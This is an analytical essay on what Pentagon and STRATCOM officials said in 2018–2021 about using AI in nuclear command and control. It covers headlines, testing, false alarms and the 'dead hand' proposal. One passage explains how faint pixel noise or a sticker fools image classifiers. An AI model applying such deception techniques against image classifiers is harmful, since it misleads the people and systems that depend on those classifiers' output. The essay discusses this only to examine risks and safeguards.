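Freedberg's story ran under the headline "No AI For Nuclear Command & Control: JAIC's Shanahan". In a headline, a name after a colon marks the source of a statement, so a reader would think that Shanahan had said this or something very close to it. None of his quoted remarks goes that far. His flat "no" was a reply to the dead hand article, and "nuclear command and control" was the area where he would pause. The headline applies the "no" to that whole area, which, taken literally, could exclude even maintenance software.

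The line under the headline is more accurate. It says the JAIC "won't automate nuclear response", which matches Shanahan's answer about the dead hand and concerns only his own office.

Freedberg also paraphrased Shanahan in the body of the story. He wrote that in films, nuclear launch controls are the first thing that generals hand over to AI, while Shanahan says "that's the last thing he would integrate AI with". This paraphrase is about launch controls, a narrower subject than nuclear command and control. Calling something "the last thing" one would do usually means that one would never do it, but the words could also mean that Shanahan would integrate AI with launch controls after everything else.

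The rest of the story gives some support to the second meaning, because it describes such a list. The JAIC was starting with engine breakdowns and maps of natural disasters, and it planned to move on to intelligence analysis and targeting in 2020. AI would reach command posts before weapons. The story does not quote the words that Freedberg was paraphrasing, so we cannot tell from it whether Shanahan meant "never" or "not until the end". His remarks about immaturity and testing would fit either meaning.

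A headline based only on the quotations would have read something like "Pentagon AI chief rejects automated nuclear launch, urges caution on the rest". It would have been longer and duller, but it would have given readers a more accurate idea of what the general had ruled out.

### What the remark could commit anyone to

The Pentagon was beginning to modernize NC3 at the time. Breaking Defense reported that the JAIC had no part in that work, so Shanahan was ruling out something his office had not been asked to do.

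STRATCOM and the services were responsible for decisions about NC3. But they were probably still working out who controlled what, since Harvey thought it was too soon to judge the long-term effect of putting STRATCOM's commander in charge. Klare (2020) points out in *‘Skynet’ Revisited* that the Pentagon's fiscal year 2021 request included $7 billion for NC3, more than for any single nuclear weapon program. The budget documents did not list more automation as a goal, but Klare expected AI to play a part in almost every aspect of the upgrade.

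Shanahan's remark is better understood as expert testimony than as policy, since it did not bind the people who ran NC3. His job was to get AI into use across the Defense Department, and he had just spent half an hour promoting it. A warning against one use of AI is more believable from someone with professional reasons to recommend it than from someone with reasons to oppose it. The remark is therefore fairly good evidence of how people close to the technology saw it in 2019.

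It also had little bearing on the AI that the JAIC was building for conventional forces. Shanahan wanted AI in intelligence analysis, command posts and eventually weapons. Klare argues that the Pentagon meant to connect its automated command systems for conventional war to the nuclear ones over time. If so, JAIC software could still inform nuclear decisions, even though the office stayed out of nuclear work. For example, a JAIC tool might wrongly identify a convoy of fuel trucks as mobile missile launchers leaving their base. The tool would have no link to any nuclear system, but an analyst might pass its finding to the officers assessing whether an attack was coming.

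### How later writers passed it on

Later writers usually repeated Shanahan's words in their text and put the headline in their notes. Klare's 2020 article quotes the "pause", the "no", the "ultimate human decision" and the "immaturity", and gives the headline only in an endnote. *How Joe Biden can use confidence-building measures for military uses of AI* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2021) lists the story, with its headline, in its references. CSET's own page about the conference includes the headline in a list of press coverage, without the remarks. Someone who looked only at such lists would see the most sweeping version of what Shanahan said and miss the quotations in Klare's article, which are much closer to the original.

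Even when Klare quoted Shanahan accurately, he changed the meaning of the "pause" by putting it in a different context each time. In 2020 he used it to show that military officers were alarmed by the dead hand proposal, and did not mention having asked a question. In *Assessing the Dangers*, the pause is Shanahan's answer to Klare's question about AI in computerized command systems. *The Future of AI Is War* (Klare 2023) describes a war in which an automated command system retaliates with tactical nuclear weapons, then says that Klare had questioned Shanahan about "such a risky possibility". A pause over automated retaliation would be rather unsurprising, and much narrower than a pause over AI in nuclear command systems. *Assessing the Dangers* is the most reliable guide to what Shanahan was answering, because only that version gives the wording of the question.

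Klare also joined remarks that Breaking Defense had printed separately. In *The Future of AI Is War*, nuclear command is the "ultimate human decision" *and so* "we have to be very careful". Klare added the "and so", which makes the principle the reason for the care. In the original, the words right after "careful" are about immature technology. Klare then adds "before applying AI to NC3", in square brackets, to Shanahan's request for time to test and evaluate. The addition is a reasonable guess at what Shanahan meant, but it turns the remark into a plan to use AI in NC3 once the tests are done, which is nearly the opposite of the headline.

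## How the Pentagon's AI center described the risks of AI, 2019–2021

Shanahan's remarks on nuclear command were a small part of what he said publicly about the risks of AI. As director of the JAIC, he talked much more about helicopter parts, bad data and China. He worried both that the Pentagon would field software that did not work and that it would adopt AI too slowly. These concerns conflicted, because testing software properly takes time. He wanted the military to move quickly in nearly every area except nuclear command, where he favored caution.

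### Unreliable software as the main hazard

Shanahan testified to a Senate subcommittee in March 2019, six months before he spoke at Georgetown, when he had been in the job for just over two months and had a staff of 30. Sen. Gary Peters asked the witnesses for their biggest ethical concerns about military AI. Shanahan acknowledged that people outside the Pentagon worried most about lethal autonomous weapons, but said that "what we are most concerned about" was how well the algorithms performed, since some had failure modes (Senate Armed Services Committee, *Hearing to Receive Testimony on Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*, 2019). No senator asked about nuclear command, and none of the witnesses brought it up.

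Peter Highnam, deputy director of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, had just shown the senators an example of a failure mode. A trained program correctly recognized a photograph of a panda, but after someone added a faint layer of noise, it identified the animal as a gibbon "with high certainty", although the picture looked the same to a person. In another example, a sticker on a stop sign made a program read it as a speed limit sign. Programs like these add up small contributions from many thousands of pixels. If every pixel shifts slightly in the direction that favors "gibbon", nobody can see the change, but the total is enough to reverse the answer. Testing the program on ordinary photographs would not reveal the problem. Highnam warned that an enemy could use such tricks to take "camouflage and deception to a whole new level".

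Shanahan wanted to address these risks by testing AI before fielding it. He had previously run Project Maven, which used machine learning to find objects in drone video. He told the senators that although the algorithms were brittle, Maven had put every one through a "rigorous and disciplined process" before fielding it. At Georgetown he said that experiments, simulations and wargames would show what AI could and could not do. The military had done this with every earlier technology, and he said he didn't "expect this to be any different."

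That was probably too confident. Engineers can test an aircraft part at extreme heat and load and be fairly sure how it will behave in between, but a machine-learning program can do well on thousands of test cases and still fail on one that looks almost identical to them. By April 2025, Shanahan had at least partly changed his mind and was arguing that the military would have to overhaul how it tests technology before it could use AI-powered weapons, as Waterman (2025) reported in *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*.

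Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, accepts that AI can help with maintenance and planning in the nuclear forces, but argues that some of the risks are inherent in machine learning. If so, "immaturity", the word Shanahan used at Georgetown, is misleading, because it suggests that these risks will disappear as the technology develops. Some of the reasons for keeping machine learning away from nuclear warning might then be permanent.

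It was also unclear who would do all the testing. In May 2020 Shanahan said the JAIC would be the "gold standard" for testing AI, according to FedScoop's *Military's AI hub is ready to think about war*. Lt. Gen. Michael Groen, who succeeded him in October 2020, did not expect the JAIC's shared platform to test all of the department's AI. He said the center could "define standards and best practices", as Breaking Defense (2020) reported. The assurances about rigorous testing therefore depended largely on the armed services, which built most of the systems.

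### From helicopters to targeting

The JAIC started with helicopter maintenance and disaster relief before moving to intelligence and targeting, and its early reasons for this order were mostly practical rather than about safety. In *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*, his written testimony for the March 2019 hearing, Shanahan (2019) said the center chose the H-60 helicopter because there was enough data to train algorithms and the return on investment would be measurable. He called disaster relief "inspiring" and said that it could save lives and reuse tools from Project Maven. He also wanted early successes that would persuade the rest of the department.

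Shanahan gave the safety explanation more clearly in an interview with West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, probably from late 2019. He said the Pentagon was trying AI in "lower-consequence operations" before "higher-consequence and higher-risk warfighting operations", so that it could learn without risking lives. He may have had this reason in mind all along.

Ranking uses by the consequences of failure also helps explain the nuclear exception. If a program has a probability *p* of failing badly in a given year, and the failure would do harm *C*, the expected harm is *p* × *C*. If the Pentagon accepted the same expected harm from every program, the failure rate it could tolerate would fall as *C* rose. A missed engine fault might kill a helicopter crew of four. A nuclear war that killed 40 million people would be ten million times as deadly, so software that could start one would have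 to fail ten million times less often. Shanahan did not put it in these terms, but similar reasoning would place nuclear command on the same scale as other uses, at the end with the worst consequences. This reasoning leaves out his other reason, that using nuclear weapons is a human decision.

Lessons learned low on such a scale may not apply higher up. The JAIC picked helicopters partly because there was enough data on them, but there is not enough data on nuclear attacks.

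Shanahan's categories were also loose. In *The Pentagon's AI Chief Prepares for Battle*, a Wired profile, Groll (2019) reported that his "lower consequence missions" included speeding up artillery support, in which soldiers radio coordinates to a howitzer that may be miles away. A mistake there could easily kill the wrong people. The harm intelligence software can do depends on who acts on its output. In the West Point interview, Shanahan counted intelligence and surveillance as lower-consequence, but the account of his Georgetown talk listed intelligence analysis among the combat-related work to come later.

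On his last day, at the end of May 2020, Shanahan said the center was ready to turn to warfare, though FedScoop noted that it would start with projects such as faster communications rather than "killer robots". The center had just given Booz Allen Hamilton, a defense contractor, an $800 million task order to begin this work. Some of the products would be part of the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to destroying it. In a farewell talk on June 4, Shanahan said the center had grown from four volunteers to 185 people with a $1.3 billion budget and now had to produce results: "This is about delivery first and foremost" (C4ISRNET's *Interim director takes over Joint Artificial Intelligence Center*).

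Groen then gave up much of the control over what came next. Under what he called "JAIC 2.0", the center stopped concentrating on its own projects in set areas and became an "enabling organization" that helped others build AI (Datar, 2021, *Lt. Gen Michael Groen*). Shanahan had chosen the order of work for only one office, and his choice could not bind the military services. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy includes a project to use AI agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (Defense One, 2026).

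### "Terminator" as hype

Shanahan played down fears of killer robots. He told the senators that the algorithms Project Maven had fielded were "light years away from SKYNET", the AI that starts a nuclear war in the Terminator films. At Georgetown he called the hype "a little dangerous, because it's uninformed most of the time", and said he did not expect the worst case any time soon.

Shanahan was right that the technology of 2019, which a sticker could fool, was not about to seize control of anything. But the comparison with Skynet confuses a machine that turns against its makers with a government that gives a machine control of nuclear weapons. People could hand over that control with quite simple software, and Shanahan had to reject a similar proposal, the dead hand, at the same event where he dismissed the Skynet scenario.

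Software doesn't have to be very capable to cause a disaster. Horowitz worried that a future Petrov would trust an ordinary wrong answer. Shanahan had a similar concern about failure modes, so his views were closer to his critics' than the talk of Terminators suggests.

He told the Combating Terrorism Center that he was "very concerned" about AI-generated disinformation, including forged audio and video, which had grown from an annoyance to a serious national security threat within a few years. He expected forgers and the people trying to detect their work to keep adapting to each other. He did not connect this to nuclear weapons, but a convincing forgery of a leader announcing an attack could be dangerous in a crisis even if no military system used AI.

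After retiring, Shanahan remained skeptical that AI was on course to cause human extinction. But in comments that Marcus reprinted in *Retired US Air Force General Jack Shanahan on the Anthropic-Pentagon tensions*, he wrote that no large language model "in its current form" belonged in a fully autonomous lethal weapon. Like his pause at Georgetown, this objection depends on the state of the technology.

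### Falling behind China

Shanahan also warned that the United States could lose if it fell behind in AI. In December 2019, he asked an interviewer to imagine that in 15 years China had a fully AI-enabled military and the United States did not. He said this would bring "an unacceptably high risk of failure" because of the speed of future fighting, the U.S. Naval War College reported in *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Director Tells Naval War College Audience*. The report also paraphrases him as saying that AI was a strategic competition rather than an arms race.

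The example is rather extreme, since nobody in the debate was proposing that the United States go without military AI for 15 years. It is little help in deciding whether to spend an extra year testing a particular system. Shanahan also said that the military had to speed up "regardless of what China does or does not do". If so, evidence about China should not affect the pace much.

His argument also resembles Lowther and McGiffin's case for the dead hand, which rested on speed. He accepted the argument from speed for conventional forces but rejected an automated nuclear response, so he did not consider speed alone a sufficient reason to automate. These positions are consistent if the harm from a mistake matters more than the delay, which is very plausible for nuclear weapons.

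Shanahan was still pressing for speed on his last day, when he said, "I would say we have to go faster." Earlier that year, after meetings in Brussels, he had complained that some European countries risked "becoming immobilized by debates about regulation and the ethics" of military AI. He acknowledged that some NATO members suspected the American effort of focusing too much on lethal weapons, and said they preferred lower-consequence uses, according to FedScoop.

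Groen made a similar argument in March 2021, when he told an industry conference that the military had to scale up its use of AI or fall behind its adversaries (Adamczyk, 2021, *US military must accelerate use of artificial intelligence, JAIC chief says*). The next month he questioned whether the JAIC was moving fast enough, saying, "sometimes I lay awake at night and say the answer's no".

Critics reply that haste carries its own risks. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, warned in a later report that relying on AI could reduce people to data points on a screen and make soldiers less sensitive to killing. It objected that technology and government leaders nevertheless insist the military is too slow. These risks show that speed alone is not enough, as Shanahan's insistence on testing suggests he knew, but they do not show that a slower United States would be safe from China.

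### Norms instead of "arms control"

At Georgetown, Shanahan said he did not use the term "arms control" for AI and found it unhelpful, because AI is "largely a commercial technology". He was much more interested in international rules and norms, "at least as a starting point". Breaking Defense added that norms do not bind the United States the way formal agreements do. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, by contrast, was seeking a global ban on all AI weapons.

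Shanahan's reason is a stronger objection to a treaty that limits AI itself than to one that limits a particular use. Governments can count missiles but not algorithms that any company may own. However, chlorine is a common industrial chemical, and a treaty still bans its use as a weapon. The objection is weaker still for nuclear command, since only a few governments have nuclear weapons and none of them buys its launch procedures from commercial suppliers. One could therefore agree with Shanahan about AI in general and still want a binding agreement that software must never launch nuclear weapons.

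Compliance with a treaty would be hard to check, even for a government that rejected Shanahan's commercial argument and wanted one. An inspector might see that an officer sits at a console but not whether software could bypass the officer, and a country could change the software after the inspector left. Lin lists the difficulty of international verification among the principles that should guide the use of AI with nuclear weapons.

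Formal talks were not going well. United Nations negotiators had planned 25 days of discussion on lethal autonomous weapons for 2020 and 2021. By March 2021 they had held one five-day session, partly because of the pandemic and partly because some states refused to attend meetings that were not fully in person, a participant said at an event held by CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank. Informal contacts may be easier to keep going. In a 2026 interview that CNAS (2026) publicized, Shanahan discussed unofficial talks on AI between Americans and Chinese.

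### Whether Russia and China test less

Shanahan told the Georgetown audience that "real rigor in test and evaluation" set the United States apart, and added, "I do not see that same approach in Russia or China." In the West Point interview, he said that authoritarian governments often have fewer barriers to fielding technology. He gave no example of a poorly tested Russian or Chinese system on either occasion. He may well be right about Russia and China, but both countries keep much of their weapons testing secret, so not seeing rigor is weak evidence that there is none.

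Defense Secretary Mark Esper said in a speech published by the Department of Defense that Russia had announced AI-enabled autonomous systems for ground vehicles, aircraft, nuclear submarines, and command and control. The announcement is evidence of ambition, but not of careless testing. Nor does it show that Russia was automating nuclear launches, since a submarine can use AI for navigation.

People who accepted the claim drew different conclusions from it. Hawkish skeptics feared that American robots that stopped to ask a human for permission would lose to less restrained ones. Shanahan thought that any advantage from skipping the safeguards would be temporary and that the United States should publicly criticize rivals who ignored ethical principles. Dovish skeptics thought the American safeguards were too easy to bypass, according to Breaking Defense.

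If Russia or China really did test less, criticism would be a fairly weak response where nuclear weapons are involved, because a false alarm in a badly tested Russian warning system could kill Americans. The United States would have good reason to help its rivals test better or to seek an agreement with them.

### Groen on escalation

Groen seems to have come closest to the nuclear question in November 2020. The Army had recently tested an AI that found targets in satellite images and sent their coordinates to artillery in under 20 seconds. Groen called such uses of AI exciting but "not enough", and warned that misapplied AI could cause "rapid escalation and strategic instability". Pentagon officials often use "strategic" for nuclear matters, so he may have been thinking of nuclear war. But he was speaking at a conference about connecting conventional forces, and Breaking Defense quotes nothing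 from him about nuclear command.

Groen pointed to the ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon had adopted in February 2020 as a way to prevent such escalation. One of them requires AI to be "governable", which includes "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". This rule makes sense for a drone that wanders off course, but it would offer little protection against an automated nuclear response, because people would have only minutes to turn the system off. A system could also satisfy the rule with a human only on the loop, meaning someone who can intervene but whose approval isn't required.

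Groen had a good opportunity to address nuclear weapons on April 9, 2021, when he briefed reporters with Robert Work, the vice chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. The commission had just published a final report that called for a public pledge about nuclear launch decisions. In Rev's *Pentagon Briefing Transcript on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), no reporter asks about nuclear weapons and neither man raises them. The only nuclear topic is submarine reactors, which come up as a management model. Asked which of the commission's recommendations the Pentagon disagreed with, Groen said he could not think of any. This is weak evidence that he supported the nuclear pledge, since he was discussing nearly a hundred recommendations at once and went on to talk about data, ethics and training.

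Neither Groen's November speech, as reported, nor the April briefing contains anything like Shanahan's "pause", so they don't show that the JAIC kept repeating it after Shanahan left. Groen may have spoken about nuclear command elsewhere, as he gave other briefings, including a 34-minute one that appears in the Department of Defense's *Top Defense Official for Artificial Intelligence Briefs Reporters* (2020).

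In June 2021 Groen told reporters that the JAIC was focusing on decision support for commanders, which he thought "matches the maturity of AI technology today" (Defense Daily). Less than two years earlier, Shanahan had cited the technology's immaturity as a reason for caution about nuclear command. The two statements are compatible, because Groen was talking about commanders in general and the stakes in nuclear command are far higher. But Groen considered AI ready to advise military decision-makers, the use that Shanahan's remarks had left most uncertain. He also saw a risk in this use, having said in November that the military needed to think about "how the machine is queuing up decisions for humans to make". That concern is greater for a president who has only a few minutes to choose.

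## What the command in charge of nuclear forces said, 2018–2021

STRATCOM, not Shanahan or Groen, had authority over what the new NC3 would contain. Its commander, Gen. John Hyten, had told a reporter long before the Georgetown conference that AI could have an important role in the new system. Hyten, the director of STRATCOM's NC3 Enterprise Center and the general in charge of defending North America all said that machines would not make the decisions, but none of them said that AI should stay out of NC3.

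### "Somebody has to check"

Hyten gave his interview at the Pentagon on a Thursday, just before the Space Symposium, according to Breaking Defense's *STRATCOM’s Hyten On B-21, Columbia Class, NC3* (2018). It was probably Thursday, April 12, 2018, when he also spoke at the Pentagon for Defense & Aerospace Report's *STRATCOM’s Hyten on Deterring Russia, Modernizing the Nuclear Triad* (2018). The interview came 17 months before Shanahan spoke, and more than a year before War on the Rocks published a proposal for an American dead hand.

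Hyten had just sent the chairman of the Joint Chiefs the operational requirements for the next generation of NC3 when a Breaking Defense reporter asked him how AI would affect NC3 and nuclear operations. "I think AI can play an important part," Hyten said. He added that anything in the nuclear enterprise "has to have people in place at critical points", because there could be no mistakes and "somebody has to check". He concluded that humans had to be in the loop in this case. The reporter treats the need for people as the more important point, but Hyten does not rank the two in the quoted remarks.

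He spoke of critical "points", so he probably wanted people involved in more steps than the launch decision. Earlier in the interview he had described one such step, checking whether an alert of a missile launch is valid. He said this is the first thing he asks himself when an alert reaches him, and that the military keeps humans at the radars and missile operations centers to answer it. Wanting people at these earlier steps goes further than Shanahan's principle, which concerned only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

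Hyten's rule bars AI from authorizing a launch but allows it to issue a warning or recommend a response, as long as a person reviews the result. He also said "in the loop", although Pentagon policy at the time referred to humans either in or on the loop. If he chose the phrase carefully, he was also excluding a system that would launch unless an officer stopped it.

A person's review is a weaker check if software also chooses what that person sees. Hyten did not discuss this in the interview, but he told a related story that August in *USSTRATCOM at DoDIIS Worldwide Conference* (2018), a speech in Omaha. North Korea had fired a missile over Japan during a visit by Defense Secretary Mattis the previous fall. Mattis sat beside Hyten in the command center and admired how much he knew about the missile's path. Hyten gave much of the credit to an assistant who sat behind him, listened to what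 he said and put the right picture on the right screen before he asked.

Decision-support software could plausibly do that assistant's job. The assistant has some influence, because a busy commander may never look at the pictures the assistant leaves out. Hyten did not propose automating the job, and in the same speech he said data are "just tools" until people turn them into information.

In his written testimony to the Senate in February 2019, *Statement of John E. Hyten* (2019), Hyten promised improvements that included "decision support tools to the President". He did not mention AI in the part about nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), though he listed it among the technologies China was pursuing, so whether he expected the president's tools to use AI is unclear. A later commander, Gen. Anthony Cotton, said they would in a 2024 speech that the Department of Defense published.

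### A network too large to test line by line

In that testimony Hyten complained that the country had become afraid of failure and "must accept some healthy failures" if it wanted to move fast. This seems to conflict with his statement that nuclear operations allow no mistakes. He more or less reconciled the two that April in U.S. Strategic Command's *Space Symposium Media Roundtable* (2019), where he said he wanted engineers to risk a failed test or program, but not "life and limb". In other words, a prototype could fail, but the system on duty could not. That rule is sensible for rockets but harder to follow with machine learning, because tests can miss some of its failures.

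Hyten also told the reporters that he wanted the new network to have "a near infinite number of pathways" through military and commercial satellites, buried fiber and links between aircraft, so that an enemy could never work out which one to block. The old NC3 sent a message along a known, hardened line, through a particular satellite or cable, and STRATCOM certified and defended that line. In the new network, encryption at both ends would protect a message on a commercial link. He acknowledged that the commercial links would probably not survive a nuclear war, so the network would need others.

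The difficulty was certifying the system. If a message makes ten hops and has five possible links at each, it has 5<sup>10</sup> possible routes, or nearly 10 million. Testing one route every second would take almost four months, and some of the links would change in that time. Hyten said that the president would always have to trust the system and that "we don't know how to do that yet".

Machine learning might help choose among the routes, though Hyten did not say so. The certification problem resembles Shanahan's concern about testing, but it would exist even with no AI in the network. Hyten was fairly relaxed about certification because he was planning for the 2050s and beyond. He said most of the nuclear enterprise was running out of time, but on command and control "we have time to work that issue out".

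### Algorithms that would not "execute the nuclear mission"

Elizabeth Durham-Ruiz, who directed the NC3 Enterprise Center under Hyten, told Inside Defense that the center wanted to use AI and machine learning to exchange information more efficiently among decision-makers, forces and weapon systems. In the reporter's paraphrase, algorithms would not have "the ability to make decisions or execute the nuclear mission". According to the article, she also described AI and machine learning as information technology for the enterprise.

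She probably gave this interview in 2019 or very early in 2020. According to U.S. Strategic Command, her successor, Fritzemeier, said in January 2021 that the center was about two years old and that he had been its director for not quite a year. She may have spoken before Shanahan did, so her remarks are not necessarily a reply to his.

Durham-Ruiz presumably meant decisions about using nuclear weapons, since a literal ban on algorithms that "make decisions" would cover even a program that picks a route for a message. The word "execute" suggests that software would not carry out a launch order either. Software could still deliver the order, since she wanted AI to help move information between decision-makers and weapons.

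She began her example with "many different sensor systems", so she seems to have had more in mind than delivering messages. Combining sensor reports takes judgment. If a satellite detects a missile's heat and a radar then picks up an object 40 kilometers from where the missile should be, the software has to work out whether these are one missile, two missiles, or a missile and an error. If it settles on one missile and draws a single clean track, the officer at the screen may never learn that the reports disagreed. Calling this information technology makes it sound more neutral than it is, because it is decision support that affects one of the most important judgments in the system.

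Durham-Ruiz therefore ruled out AI that authorizes or carries out a launch, but largely left open the use of AI to advise on one. She was describing how the center hoped to use AI in NC3, so she was not ruling it out there altogether.

In *Modernizing the US nuclear deterrent*, an interview with the consulting firm McKinsey that probably dates from 2019, Durham-Ruiz answered a question about recruiting by saying that the center needed to "grow" more specialists, including engineers, data scientists, cognitive scientists and, last on her list, people who work on AI and machine learning. Some of the AI specialists may have been meant for office work, because the center also analyzed data to guide spending and manage risk.

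Durham-Ruiz also told McKinsey that "all architecture-design options are on the table", and that the center was comparing them on factors such as effectiveness, cybersecurity, cost, speed of acquisition and the message they would send to adversaries. She did not list human control among these examples, but she may have taken it for granted, since she began the interview by saying that NC3 exists so that the president can command the nuclear forces. She has also served as the command's chief information officer, a job that includes responsibility for AI, according to her official STRATCOM biography, *J6 Director Elizabeth Durham Ruiz*.

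### How many systems could use deep learning

Neither Hyten nor Durham-Ruiz said how much of NC3 might use AI. The best-known attempt to estimate this was *The Real Value of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command and Control*, by Philip Reiner and Alexa Wehsener, which War on the Rocks published on November 4, 2019. Reiner, a former Pentagon and National Security Council official, ran Technology for Global Security, a think tank in the San Francisco Bay Area where Wehsener was an analyst. They thought AI was already in NC3 and more was coming, so people should be discussing where to put it and at what risk. They were replying to the dead hand proposal, which they thought had distracted people from that more practical question.

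They started with existing estimates of the number of systems in NC3, which ranged from 107 to 240, and identified about 99 systems from unclassified sources. After interviewing experts on AI and on NC3, they concluded that about 39% of the 99 were plausible candidates for deep learning. They then applied that percentage to NC3 as a whole and wrote that "93-plus" systems could be involved.

The last step works only with the highest estimate of the total:

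| Number of systems in NC3 | 39% of that number |
|---|---|
| 107, the lowest estimate | 42 |
| 204, Richard's figure in January 2021 | 80 |
| 240, the highest estimate | 94 |

Richard's figure is probably the best of these, because he was in charge of the systems. The Institute for Security and Technology's *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning Decision Support and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems* (2025) also reports an estimate of "more than 200". About 80 would therefore have been a better guess than 93.

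Even the figure of 80 assumes that the hidden systems are like the visible ones. Reiner and Wehsener used the 99 systems they could find in public, not a random sample. If NC3 has 204 systems, they knew nothing about the other 105. The true number of candidates could be anywhere from 39, if none of those 105 is suitable, to 144, if all of them are. They also wrote that their figure left out many space systems, and including these would raise it. But the Institute for Security and Technology's count of more than 200 already includes systems in space, so adding satellites to a number based on that count would count some of them twice.

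A "plausible candidate" is a system that experts thought might benefit from deep learning, which does not mean that anyone planned to add it. Reiner and Wehsener expected deep learning to be put into these systems, though they say none of the designers they had spoken with intended to do so. One reason they gave was that selling new technology is "how the defense contracting world keeps its bread buttered". That is a reasonable suspicion about contractors, but it is weak evidence of what STRATCOM had decided.

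Most of their examples were communications equipment, such as the radio room on submarines, where deep learning might help a receiver pick a weak signal out of the noise. Only a ban on AI throughout NC3 would prevent this use. Their estimate suggests that such a ban might keep a useful technique out of dozens of systems, many of which have no part in judging an attack or recommending a response.

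These uses still carry risks. Reiner and Wehsener asked, among other things, how errors would add up. If a report passes through ten systems in a row and each garbles one report in 1,000, about 1% of reports will arrive garbled. Sending each report by several routes, as Hyten wanted, would help, but less so if every route used the same software and made the same mistake.

They also asked how deep learning would affect "dual phenomenology", confirming an attack with two kinds of sensor. Suppose satellites and radars each give a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If the errors are independent, both will be wrong on one day in a million. Now suppose that one program interprets the data from both and, on one day in 10,000, wrongly reads both as showing an attack. False confirmations would then be about 100 times as common, even with equally reliable sensors. This is an argument against the sensor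 fusion that Durham-Ruiz seems to have had in mind, or at least for keeping a separate check that bypasses the software.

Reiner and Wehsener were less careful with the officials' words. They quoted Hyten's "important part" but left out everything he said about people, which makes him sound more enthusiastic than he was. They also treated his brief answer and Durham-Ruiz's list of hiring needs as signs of an "intense internal debate" in the government. Those remarks are weak evidence of such a debate, though there may well have been one.

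### Richard on time pressure

Adm. Charles Richard succeeded Hyten in November 2019. On January 8, 2021, he and Fritzemeier took questions from the Defense Writers Group in a session that Richard wanted to devote to NC3. The moderator said the session had drawn a record number of reporters. Nobody, including Richard, mentioned AI. The reporters asked about arms treaties, aging missiles, replacement aircraft and the recent SolarWinds hack.

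Richard outlined the first stage of the new NC3. It would improve the system's position in space, protect it better against cyber and cryptographic threats, and let STRATCOM "dynamically reconfigure" its command and control. That reconfiguration could involve machine learning, but ordinary network software also reroutes traffic. Richard said he could not discuss the full list of features, so his silence about AI is weak evidence that the plans contained none.

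Richard did not mention AI in *The Future of Strategic Deterrence and Nuclear Modernization*, a Brookings conversation in May 2021, or in *A Conversation with Admiral Richard*, a Hudson Institute event with Heinrichs that probably took place in August 2021. He may have mentioned it in congressional testimony or elsewhere. In these three appearances, he neither ruled out nor endorsed any use of AI in NC3.

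But Richard disputed the main reason Lowther and McGiffin gave for automating the response. He told the Brookings audience that "no president ever has to make a time-urgent decision", and that he was not allowed to write a war plan that required one. If so, a president with six minutes of warning could let them pass without deciding. This doesn't address Lowther's worry that the attack might then cut the president off from the forces. Richard also thought that being able to decide quickly helps deter an attack, so he wanted to keep that option.

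Speaking with Heinrichs, Richard suggested another way to cope with shorter warning. He said warning and posture are related, so having more of one allows changes in the other. The United States once had no warning of an attack and made up for it in how it based its bombers. He was not proposing a return to that, but the example shows that a country losing warning time can move or disperse its forces instead of speeding up its decisions. A mistaken order to disperse bombers does far less harm than a mistaken launch.

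### VanHerck's search for earlier warning

Gen. Glen VanHerck, who commanded both NORAD and US Northern Command, wanted to use AI to get more warning. His commands ran the third of their Global Information Dominance Experiments from July 8 to 15, 2021, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Exercise Tests DOD's Integrated Deterrence* (2021). All 11 of the military's combatant commands took part, including STRATCOM.

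VanHerck explained the method in *NORTHCOM Commander Gen. Glen D. VanHerck Conducts Press Briefing* (2021). Software might, for instance, learn how many cars are usually parked at a rival's military site and send an alert when the number changes. Commanders could then inspect the site by satellite. He said this could give leaders days of extra notice, rather than minutes or hours, in which to move forces or pick up the phone.

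One reporter worried that such a system could feed an existing suspicion about an enemy and lead to escalation. VanHerck replied that "humans still make all the decisions in what I'm talking about", though "machines can provide options". He thought the system would have the opposite effect, because leaders who learn of a move early have more choices. That is plausible when the alert is correct. A false alert could lead the United States to move forces, which the other side might take as a threat. But with days to spare, both sides would have a good chance to discover the mistake, so this is a much safer use of AI than one that operates in the last few minutes.

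In his answer, VanHerck accepted AI that advises people but ruled out letting it make decisions. He was describing an experiment that dealt largely with disrupted supply lines, and his examples of options involved ships and aircraft, so the answer is weak evidence of a position on nuclear launches.

VanHerck's work was nevertheless close to nuclear warning, because NORAD's commander judges whether North America is under attack. He said that NORAD had applied its Pathfinder program to raw data from the North Warning System, a chain of radars in the far north. About 98% of the data had previously gone unanalyzed, so by assessing all of it, the software covered about 50 times as much as before. This should help find objects that the old system missed, such as a low-flying cruise missile. But if the rate of false alarms per unit of data stayed the same, there would also be about 50 times as many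 false alarms, so the software would need a much lower rate to avoid overwhelming the operators.

He was also in more of a hurry than Shanahan had been at Georgetown. He said that instead of spending years on testing first, as it normally would, the military could field the experiment's tools "tomorrow" and work out how to use them along the way, which he called building the bike while riding it.

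### Whether STRATCOM contradicted Shanahan

Shanahan, of the Pentagon's AI office, would pause over AI in nuclear command and control, while at STRATCOM, Hyten expected it to be important and Durham-Ruiz was planning for it. Her plans conflict with the headline "No AI For Nuclear Command & Control", but not with what Breaking Defense quoted Shanahan as saying. He asked for caution and time, and STRATCOM was designing a system for the coming decades, so a pause of several years would have fitted into Hyten's schedule.

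The officials' statements are best read as ruling out only a machine that decides to launch. Shanahan rejected the dead hand, Hyten wanted humans in the loop, and Durham-Ruiz would not let algorithms decide or execute. The distinction between automating that decision and automating other tasks is older than the debate over machine learning. Reiner and Wehsener point out that the United States once had communications rockets, much like Perimeter's, that automated the delivery of a message, but for fear of accidents never connected them to anything like a dead hand, which would also have automated the decision to send it.

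But the officials differed more than this reading suggests. Shanahan's hesitation covered more than launch decisions, and he gave the immaturity of the technology as a reason. Hyten and Durham-Ruiz did not express that doubt in their interviews. The questions may explain some of the difference, since Klare had asked Shanahan about his doubts, while Hyten's interviewer had asked what AI would do. Their jobs may also explain some of it. Shanahan's office did no work on nuclear command, so his caution there did not limit its work. STRATCOM had to replace a Cold War system, and a strict ban on AI would have made the replacement less capable.

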